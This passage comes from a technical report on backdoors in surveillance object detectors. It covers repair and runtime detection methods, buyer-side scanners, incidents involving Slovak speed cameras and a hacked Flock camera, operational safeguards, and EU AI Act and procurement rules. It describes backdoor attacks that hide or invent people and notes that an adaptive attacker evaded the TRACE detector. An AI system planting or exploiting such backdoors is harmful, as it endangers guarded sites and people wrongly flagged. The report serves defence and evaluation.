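Ordinary training losses add up errors over a huge number of candidate boxes, which would drown out the correction for one object. The researchers therefore add a penalty that applies only to the predictions for the chosen object. Let *t* be the confidence a detection needs, *s* the score for the true label and *o* the highest score for any other label. The penalty is

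ln(1 + e^(*t* − *s*)) + ln(1 + e^(*o* − *t*))

With *t* = 0.5, a person whom the detector scores 0.2 as a person and 0.7 as a dog has a penalty of 1.65. If training changes these scores to 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 1.07. The detector therefore has to both recover the right label and drop the wrong one, which prevents the duplicate boxes that complicated the results in *BadDet+*.

The same five researchers wrote *BadDet+*, and here they used its attacks and the relabelling attack from *BadDet*. In the earlier tests, the attacks from *BadDet+* succeeded on more than 90% of objects in edited pictures before any repair. They repaired three kinds of detector (FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO) with 500 clean pictures from VOC or 100 of traffic signs. The best of the ordinary methods, which included plain fine-tuning, left a median attack success rate (ASR) over objects of 94.5% on VOC and 65.3% on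 the signs. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced it to 16.3% on VOC and 3.7% on the signs.

The loss in clean performance was moderate. The researchers report that the ratio of clean mAP after repair to clean mAP before it was at most 0.10 lower, apparently compared with the ordinary methods. For a detector with an mAP of 50, that would mean losing up to five more points. With only a quarter as many clean pictures, the repair still gave a median ASR of 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on the signs.

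The results are weaker for disappearance attacks alone, which matter most to a guarded site. The median ASR after repair was 37.9% on VOC and 25.1% on the signs. The added penalty, which helped greatly against relabelling, barely changed the disappearance ASR on VOC and raised it from 13.8% to 25.1% on the signs. The researchers still recommend the penalty because a defender normally doesn't know the attacker's aim. Operators concerned mainly about missed intruders might reasonably choose a version without it.

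A repaired detector that misses an intruder in 38% of frames would probably still trigger an alarm rule, unless the misses come in long blocks. The method does not cover backdoors that create false objects.

### Repair by resetting part of the model

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) presents module inconsistency analysis, a method intended to find which part of a two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, contains a backdoor. A backdoor in one stage can make the two stages produce conflicting results, for instance when the first proposes a region with a person in it and the second classifies that region as background.

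The defender calculates the difference between the two stages' scores for each region, discards negligible differences and averages the rest. In the tests, this average was 0.46 to 0.55 for clean models and 0.61 to 0.72 for backdoored ones, so a threshold of 0.58 separated them. To repair a model, the defender resets the weights of the most inconsistent part to random values, then fine-tunes the whole detector on clean pictures.

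The paper reports average precision instead of ASR. The table gives its results on COCO for a disappearance attack, as percentages.

| Detector | Triggered pictures: before repair | Triggered: plain fine-tuning | Triggered: reset and fine-tuning | Clean pictures: before repair | Clean: plain fine-tuning | Clean: reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
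| Faster R-CNN FPN | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 | 16.4 | 30.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

The reset clearly does better than plain fine-tuning on triggered pictures, but it lowers scores on clean ones by 5.2 to 7.6 points, more than the "less than 4%" given in the abstract. The repaired detectors also score exactly the same on clean and triggered pictures on all six of the paper's accuracy measures. That is odd, because the trigger covers a little of every object, so even a detector without a backdoor should score slightly differently on the two sets. In *Detector Collapse*, adding a trigger to the pictures lowered a clean Faster R-CNN's score by about four points. The figures for triggered pictures therefore need independent confirmation.

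Finding the inconsistent part also requires images that contain the trigger, which a defender seldom has. DistScan's developers retested the scanning half of the method on Faster R-CNN. It found none of the Sponge backdoors, 56 to 78% of the Blinding ones, and over 80% of those that relabel the whole scene, but on COCO it also flagged two thirds of the clean models.

TrojAI added repair to its aims in 2022. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely remains an unsolved scientific problem. Repair can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

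### Checking pictures while the system runs

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and check each incoming image for a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, which needs only the detector's final boxes and confidence scores.

One half of TRACE looks for objects that the backdoor has created. It blends 30 unrelated backgrounds faintly into the picture, one at a time, and runs the detector on each version. The detector's confidence in a real person changes with the background, because detectors rely partly on context, but its confidence in a false person caused by a trigger barely changes. Confidence in some real objects, such as stop signs, is equally stable because they all look alike, so TRACE compares objects that have stable confidence with reference pictures and ignores those that match.

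When a trigger makes the detector miss a person, there is no bounding box to measure, so the other half of TRACE pastes a small, easily recognised object into the picture at many different places. In a clean picture, the detector finds the object almost everywhere. Near such a trigger, the detector's confidence in the object drops sharply, and when the object covers the trigger, the detector may find the missing person again. TRACE combines the measurements from both halves into one score and flags the picture if the score is too high.

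On COCO, the AUROC for the disappearance attack from *BadDet* was 0.86 to 0.88 across three detectors, so a picture with the trigger scored higher than one without it in 86 to 88% of random pairs. Detector Cleanse, an earlier method for detectors, reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the model to evade it. They conclude that evasion greatly weakens the attack, but in one test of disappearance attacks, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58, little better than guessing, while the attack success rate was still 75% (unit unclear).

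TRACE is too slow to check every frame of a live feed. Its recommended settings imply about 80 extra runs of the detector per picture, 30 for the backgrounds and 50 for the pasted objects. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, that adds 1.6 seconds, during which a camera at 30 frames a second records 48 more frames. Processing several versions at once would save some time, but the delay is far longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the added time as a limitation, and Dunnett and colleagues call the overhead of running both halves on every input prohibitive.

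A site could check one frame every two seconds on a separate processor. That makes 43,200 checks a day for each camera, so a false alarm rate of 10% would produce 4,320 false alarms. The site would have to require several warnings in a row, or run the check only when something moves in the yard but the detector draws no box.

Other methods try to undo the trigger's effect instead of reporting it. In *BDFirewall* (2025), three of these methods took 7.49, 0.40 and 0.12 seconds per input, so even the fastest took more than three times the frame budget. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) reports 11 to 27 milliseconds per input, after a start-up of about a quarter of a second. This would fit within the frame budget alone, but not when added to the 26 milliseconds of other work in the earlier example, unless the stages overlap.

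FIRE also improves as it processes more triggered inputs. In one test, the model's accuracy on triggered inputs was 5% without a defence, 23% on the first triggered input with FIRE and 86% by the tenth. At 30 frames per second, ten frames last a third of a second, so this delay might not matter much to a guarded site. However, the test measured whether the model labelled each input correctly, and correcting a label is simpler than restoring a missing bounding box.

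### What a buyer can check

The table compares what the defender needs for each method.

| Method | When | What the defender needs | Type of model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Before or during development | The complete training data | Image classifiers |
| ODSCAN | Before use | Weights and training data | Detectors |
| DistScan | Before use | Predictions before NMS, class counts from the training data, clean pictures | Detectors |
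| Adversarial fine-tuning | After a suspicion | Weights, clean labelled pictures | Detectors |
| Module inconsistency analysis | After a suspicion | Weights, clean pictures, triggered pictures | Two-stage detectors |
| TRACE | In use | Final boxes and confidence scores, public pictures | Detectors |
| DeBackdoor | Before use | The model's outputs, a few clean pictures | Image classifiers |

A buyer with neither the training data nor the weights can use only TRACE and, in principle, DeBackdoor. Like ODSCAN, DeBackdoor searches for a trigger, but it does so without access to the network's internals. It starts with a random candidate from a broad family, such as patches or colour filters, applies it to a few clean pictures, and checks how the model's outputs change. Then it alters the candidate slightly and tries again. It keeps every change that improves the candidate. Early in the search,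 it also keeps some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre candidate.

With only a few pictures, a slightly better candidate may not change any labels, so the plain success rate would not guide the search. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version that also reflects small improvements. They report almost perfect results on image classifiers. For a detector, the search would have to count missing or false boxes instead of wrong labels, and it isn't clear how well it would then work. DeBackdoor was also among the scanners that Riaz and Yu found less effective against backdoors that rarely fire.

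Both methods require a way to feed chosen pictures to the model, which a camera with a built-in detector may not offer. A buyer could make this access a condition of purchase. The supplier could also provide the class counts and the predictions before NMS, which would make DistScan possible without revealing the weights or any training pictures. Many model publishers already document what their training data contain.

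### Trackers and continuous video

The tests of DistScan, TRACE and the two repair methods all used still images. *Kill it with FIRE* fed inputs to the model one after another, which imitates the timing of a live system but not the similarity between neighbouring frames. TrackShield ran on real video, but it limits overload and does not detect backdoors. The closest evidence is still Hammoud and colleagues' finding that defences from image research have limited effect on action recognition models.

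Some of these methods would need substantial changes to work on a tracker. DistScan counts class labels, which a single-object tracker doesn't output. Module inconsistency analysis needs a region proposal stage. Adversarial fine-tuning might be easier to adapt, since a defender could search for small changes to the input that make the tracker lose its target, then train it to keep following the target despite them.

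Video gives a defender more than one chance to notice a trigger, but TRACE's results on neighbouring frames are not independent, and neither are the detector's. If TRACE caught 80% of triggered frames, its chance of missing five checked frames in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, only if its misses were independent. A fair test would run the defence on film of whole crossings and count the crossings in which it never notices the trigger, along with the false warnings it raises in a normal week.

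## Reports from deployed systems and what an attack on one would mean

As of early October 2026, no public report confirms that a deployed surveillance model contained a trained-in backdoor. The closest to a broad search comes from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoor detection. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed AI, and that most disclosed cases are proofs of concept.

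This would be more reassuring if many owners looked for backdoors. IARPA wanted TrojAI to produce software that detects backdoors before anyone deploys a model. NIST built reference datasets for the programme to test such software, as Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. Neither task involves inspecting cameras already in use. Owners often have trouble doing this themselves, since they can't examine a camera's model without logging in to it. In *AI will not fix a governance problem in your camera estate*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Rob Janssens of the camera maker Hikvision about sites where the installer has gone and nobody has the administrator's login.

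A lack of reported backdoors is weak evidence that deployed systems have none, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 sites each run a different backdoored model, each owner has a 1% chance of ever scanning for backdoors, and a scan has a 50% chance of finding one. Each backdoor then has a 0.5% chance of discovery, and the chance that none are found is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Using a backdoor wouldn't necessarily expose it, because one missed intruder looks like an ordinary error.

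Even so, such backdoors may be rare. Poisoning is difficult without access to the developer's data or training process, and recent incidents show that attackers often have easier ways to interfere with a camera.

### What recent incidents prove

In August 2026 Slovakia's National Security Authority (NBÚ) published its findings on a loaned NERO R-ONE, a roadside speed camera. The warning, *Varovanie* (2026), lists preconfigured remote access that the user cannot fully inspect, communication interfaces that differ from the documentation, and weak software security. The software that processed the measurements also differed from the declared software.

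These findings prove hidden remote access but not a backdoor in a trained model, and NBÚ did not report that anyone had used that access. The undeclared software is the most relevant finding here, because a buyer can't know which model is running without knowing which program is running.

Some press reports greatly exaggerated the scale. Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* describes nearly 300 newly installed units, but 279 was only the number in a purchase plan. Jerga (2026) reports in *Automatizácia systému odhaľovania porušení pravidiel cestnej premávky*, a Finance Ministry assessment from July, that the tender opened in 2024 was unfinished and nobody had signed a contract. The Interior Ministry told the news agency TASR that it had two test devices, which never went into live operation and had no connection to its secure databases. The supplier,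 Soitron (2026), says it has since removed both and refunded the ministry.

A month later, hackers took down a roadside camera made by Flock Safety, an American company that supplies police with records of passing vehicles. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported on 16 September that the hackers had copied nearly all the camera's data. The camera kept the encryption key for much of its recorded video in an unencrypted part of its storage, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Why just destroy them*. The copied data included detection models. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* says that journalists at Wired ran these models on test footage and that the models detected a person in a selfie.

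The incident shows that someone with physical access can copy a camera's models and run them elsewhere. An attacker could then design an adversarial pattern using the actual detector instead of a similar one. But copying a model from one camera doesn't let anyone change the models in other cameras. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) notes that the investigation did not involve a remote breach of Flock's cloud network. Flock said it lacked enough detail to assess the claims.

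Two other reports about Flock describe access that an attacker could exploit. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* found that anyone online could open the control panels of at least 60 cameras, change settings and download 30 days of video. An attacker with that much access may not need a backdoor. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that freelance workers in the Philippines label footage for training. An attack on annotations, such as the one in *CIS-BA*, would need this kind of access. The report does not show that anyone mislabelled footage on purpose.

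Attackers also targeted camera software in autumn 2026. The security company GreyNoise saw attempts between 2 September and 1 October to exploit a five-year-old flaw in Hikvision cameras and recorders in Ukraine, according to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign*. The researchers could not confirm that any attempt succeeded. Another company, Huntress, investigated a "handful of incidents" in which intruders entered company networks through camera management software. TechRadar's *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software* says the analysts could not identify the product with certainty.

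Neither company reported that an attacker had replaced a camera's model. The attackers may have had other aims. Huntress describes cameras as a way into a company's wider network, and Cybernews recounts reports that Israel used Iran's traffic cameras for years to spy on officials, which would require the cameras to keep working.

In October 2025, police in Baltimore County drew their guns and ordered a student, Taki Allen, to the ground outside his school after surveillance software mistook his snack for a gun. Anna Gielas describes the case in an essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs. No attack is known to have been involved, but the case shows that a false detection can put someone in danger within minutes. A backdoor that creates false objects could have the same result, since police respond to the alert without knowing what caused it.

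### Four uses and four kinds of error

The effects of a missed object, an invented object, a wrong identity or a late result depend on what the site uses the system for. The table is based on how people normally use the output, because none of the experiments described above measured these effects at a working site.

| Use | Missed object | Invented object | Wrong identity | Late result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
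| Perimeter alarm | Nobody responds to the intruder | Guards respond to nothing, or confront someone harmless | A rule about staying too long restarts its timer | Guards arrive after the intruder has gone |
| Crowd counting | Staff let more people into a full area | Staff close an entrance unnecessarily | The number present stays right, but the number of different visitors is wrong | Staff rely on a count from before the crowd grew |
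| Following a person across cameras | The trail ends | The trail leads somewhere the person never went | Guards stop a bystander | Guards go to a place the person has left |
| Searching stored footage | The person does not appear in the results | Investigators pursue a false lead | Someone else becomes a suspect | The system may overwrite footage before anyone copies it |

### Safeguards for a perimeter alarm

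A guard watching the yard on a screen can see an intruder the detector missed, but many guards look only after an alarm. A site therefore needs another source of alarms, such as a door contact, an infrared beam or a vibration sensor on the fence. Suppose a backdoor hides the intruder from the camera system in 90% of crossings, and the fence sensor misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both systems miss the intruder in 4.5% of crossings. A second detection model can also help if it does not contain the same backdoor.

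Letting either the cameras or the fence sensors raise an alarm produces more false alarms. If the cameras cause three a night and the fence sensors four, guards have to check about seven. Requiring both systems to detect an intruder would remove most of these, but an attacker would then have to defeat only one system. A better arrangement is to let either system alert a guard to check the screen, but require confirmation before anyone confronts a person.

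A guard who checks the picture will usually see immediately that a reported person isn't there, but guards may stop checking after too many false alarms. Identity errors, such as giving the same person a new identity number, are harder to notice. In a yard that should be empty, a simple backup is to time how long anyone has been there, regardless of identity, because this timer doesn't restart when a person's number changes.

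Live video can look normal while the analysis is far behind, so the system should display the age of the last frame it analysed and warn the guard when that age passes a set limit. A fence sensor with its own alarm line would still work if too many detection boxes overloaded the video processor.

### Safeguards for crowd counting

In crowd counting, the backdoors that matter most affect the whole scene, because hiding one person changes the count by only one. Suppose a station platform can safely hold 500 people. If 700 are present and the model misses 30% of them, the display shows 490 and staff continue to let people in. Ticket gates that count entries and exits would reveal the error, as would an employee on the platform. The raw recording would help only with a later investigation.

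A count that is too high can also be dangerous. If staff respond by closing an entrance, people may gather in the street outside, out of view of the station's cameras. Staff should look at the platform before they act on a sudden jump in the count, and a second model could show whether the jump is real.

Delays matter when the crowd grows quickly. If 60 more people arrive than leave each minute, a count that is two minutes old is 120 people too low. The gates would catch this error too, since they don't depend on the video processor.

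None of the experiments described earlier tested a crowd-counting model. Some of these models estimate the density of people across the picture instead of drawing a box around each person, so the results for detectors may not apply to them.

### Safeguards for following a person across cameras

When someone leaves one camera's view and enters another's, the system has to decide from their appearance whether it is the same person. If each match is correct 95% of the time, six in a row will all be correct about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). More than a quarter of such trails would break or lead to somebody else.

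The best safeguard against a wrong identity is for a guard to compare the pictures from before and after each handover. Travel times can also expose a mistake. If two cameras are 400 metres apart and the sightings are 20 seconds apart, the person would have had to move at 20 metres a second. Door-card records can help inside a building, although someone other than the owner may be carrying the card.

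Invented sightings would often fail the same checks. If the system misses a sighting, a guard can search the raw recordings from cameras near the last reliable one. But those recordings can also be incomplete, because some cameras move or zoom. Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* quotes 404 Media on a type of Flock camera that can automatically zoom in on people. If a backdoor makes such a camera ignore one person and zoom in on another, the ignored person may never be recorded. A fixed camera with a wide view would provide a backup.

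A late result sends guards to the wrong place. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 42 metres in half a minute, so the guards' display needs to show when the camera recorded each sighting.

### Safeguards for searching stored footage

US police have searched Flock footage for people at least hundreds of times, using descriptions such as "person on skateboard", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Search software can answer quickly if another model has already described the footage and stored the descriptions. But if that model missed a person, no search of its descriptions will find that person.

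People who review a system's results can reject wrong ones, but to find a person the system missed, they would have to watch the raw recording or run a second model on it. An empty list of results therefore doesn't prove that a person wasn't there.

Reviewers can also make mistakes when the search returns a candidate. The software selects people who resemble the person in the search image, so even a wrong candidate will often look convincing. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a picture from a shop's surveillance video. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as proof of where the person was at the time, is a much stronger check.

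A slow search is mostly an inconvenience, unless the system deletes the recording before the search reaches it. Investigators can avoid losing footage this way by copying the raw video for the relevant period before they start searching.

### People wrongly flagged

A missed intruder can lead to theft, sabotage or injury, while a false alert can lead to an arrest or to armed police confronting an innocent person. Operators who count only missed intruders will tend to choose settings that produce more false alerts, which shifts the risk onto the people they watch.

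False alerts can greatly outnumber real ones even when each camera rarely makes a mistake. Suppose 1,000 cameras look for guns and each raises one false alert every 1,000 days. The system then raises one false alert a day, or 365 a year. If a real gun appears once a year and reviewers confirm 1% of the false alerts, police confront between three and four innocent people for every person with a gun.

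The Baltimore case shows that correctly reviewing an alert may not protect people if the cancellation does not reach everyone who can call the police. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security staff had cancelled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal still reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

Sometimes the mistake is human error. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* mentions a car reviewer whom police "ambushed" because of a mistyped number plate. The alert would have matched the typed entry, so anyone checking it would have needed to go back to the original report to find the error.

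Automation can remove opportunities to notice an error. The Slovak project was meant to process speed camera records automatically and send the results to vehicle owners. Jerga lists less room for human error among its aims and says planners expected it to detect nearly 20 times as many offences. If a backdoor or an ordinary fault produced false readings, owners might be the first to check them. They would need the original picture to contest a fine.

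If a backdoor's trigger is an item of shop-bought clothing and it causes a false gun alert, police could confront anyone wearing that item. Sites should therefore save and compare the images that caused false alerts, since an object that recurs in them might reveal a backdoor.

### When many sites share one model

A backdoor in a shared model can make detectors at many sites fail together because the same trigger works on all of them, whereas ordinary errors at different sites mostly happen independently. Suppose intruders enter ten sites on the same night. If each site uses a different detector that misses 2% of intruders, the chance that all ten go undetected is 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 million billion. If all the sites use one backdoored detector that misses 90% of people with the trigger, and every intruder has the trigger, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

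A second camera at the same site improves the view, but if it runs the same model, it may miss the same person. Even detectors from two suppliers can share a backdoor if both suppliers started from the same pretrained weights. A buyer who wants an independent second model therefore has to ask where each supplier got its weights and training data.

Many surveillance cameras could plausibly run the same model, because many places use cameras from the same makers. The New Republic's *Hacked Data Shows What Flock Cameras Really Record* puts the number of Flock cameras in the tens of thousands, while Jalopnik's *Hackers Figured Out How Flock Camera Systems Actually Work* gives more than 100,000. The camera that the hackers copied ran about 20 applications, and The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) lists receiving updates among their tasks. In England, 73% of local councils and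 57% of secondary schools had cameras from Hikvision or Dahua, according to Gielas. None of these figures measures how many cameras run the same model.

Shared models also have an advantage, since an operator who finds a backdoor at one site can warn all the others, and the supplier can replace the model everywhere with one update. But an altered update could spread just as quickly. Installing updates at a few sites first helps to catch ordinary faults but, like other acceptance tests, would probably miss a backdoor. Running the old and new versions side by side at a few sites would give operators a better chance of noticing a difference if the trigger appeared.

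### What recordings can reveal later

Once a site learns that its detector had a backdoor, it can run a clean model on old video to look for people the backdoored model missed. It cannot do this if it kept only the detections, because a person the model missed left no entry or picture to examine. Stored detections can still reveal some invented objects and identity changes, for example when a track appears in the middle of an empty area.

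The copied Flock camera shows how much a system can discard. It generated about 1.6 million images in roughly 21 days of recorded activity, but selected and cropped the useful ones before sending them to the company. The hackers found 27,321 clips of one or two seconds each, about 8 to 15 hours in total. TechSpot reports more than 27,000 failed attempts to save full-resolution images because the storage was full, and the joint investigation quoted in Townhall's *Hackers Reveal the Terrifying Truth About the Flock Surveillance State* (2026) says that older logs had been overwritten or were unrecoverable. If a detector decides which frames to keep, the frames showing a person whom a backdoor hides from it are the most likely to be lost.

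Keeping all the video for a long time would solve this problem but put people's privacy at risk. The exposed Flock cameras let strangers download 30 days of people's movements. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices say that owners should usually delete footage after a few days, and need stronger reasons to keep it beyond 72 hours. A backdoor might be discovered months later, when footage deleted on that schedule would be gone.

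One compromise is to let something other than the suspect detector choose which video to keep. A fence sensor or a simple motion check could mark short stretches for longer storage, and the site could add a small random sample. Keeping one random minute of every hour would preserve at least part of a given ten-second crossing only about 2% of the time, but it could provide test footage for a new detector without keeping everything.

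### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning), and inputs designed to make a model err. The article therefore covers both backdoors and adversarial attacks, but it does not prescribe a particular scanner or a maximum attack success rate. The words "where appropriate" also leave room for dispute about how much testing is enough.

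Whether a surveillance system is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. It also lists systems that authorities use to detect people in border control, and safety components of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

The four uses above therefore fall under different rules:

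- A perimeter detector is on the list if border authorities use it to find people, but a similar detector at a private warehouse normally is not.
- A crowd counter that identifies nobody is not on the list as such, although one that serves as a safety component in a listed kind of infrastructure could be.
- Following someone across cameras is on the list if the system identifies them from a biometric database. Matching an unknown person's clothes from one camera to the next is harder to classify.
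- Searching stored footage for a face in a database is on the list, while searching for "orange vest" does not by itself count as biometric identification.

The Act separately prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

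Most duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Sites that buy a system before then will have to rely mainly on their contracts.

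Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border authorities. This protects people from wrong matches but does not catch missed ones. Article 12 has the same limitation, since the minimum records for these systems include the input that led to a match but not input that produced no match.

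### Standards and procurement guidance

The 2025 edition of NIST's voluntary taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) gives buyers and suppliers common terms for attacks, which helps them write precise contracts. For models like these detectors, it distinguishes attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. An overload attack affects availability because results arrive too late, while a backdoor that hides people affects integrity because the results are wrong. A contract that promises only uptime would not cover wrong or missing bounding boxes.

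*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, recommends validating training data, checking it for anomalies and using more resilient training methods. A camera buyer can't do any of this and has to ask the developer for evidence that it was done. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), guidance from the US agencies CISA and NSA with partners abroad, can help buyers decide what to ask for. It advises organisations to record where their data came from and to use checksums and digital signatures to detect changes.

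In its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025), the UK government asks developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a camera lets its owner calculate the hash of the installed model, the owner can check that the model is the version the developer released. A matching hash rules out later tampering with the file, but not a backdoor already in the model at release.

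Public buyers in the EU can also use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, so a buyer can adapt them for a perimeter detector that Annex III doesn't cover. For surveillance, the most useful additions would be the right to test the installed model with images the buyer chooses, notice of every model change, and access to the raw video behind disputed alerts.

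The Slovak case shows why buyers cannot rely on a supplier's assurances alone. On 6 August 2026, Soitron rejected claims that the speed cameras came from Russia. Four days later, it reported serious suspicions that their origin differed from what the importer had declared. The company said it had passed on the information it had at the time, so even an honest supplier may not know what it is selling. NBÚ found the undeclared software by examining a single loaned device. Buyers could make a similar examination a condition of purchase, checking the device for hidden remote access and scanning the model file for backdoors.
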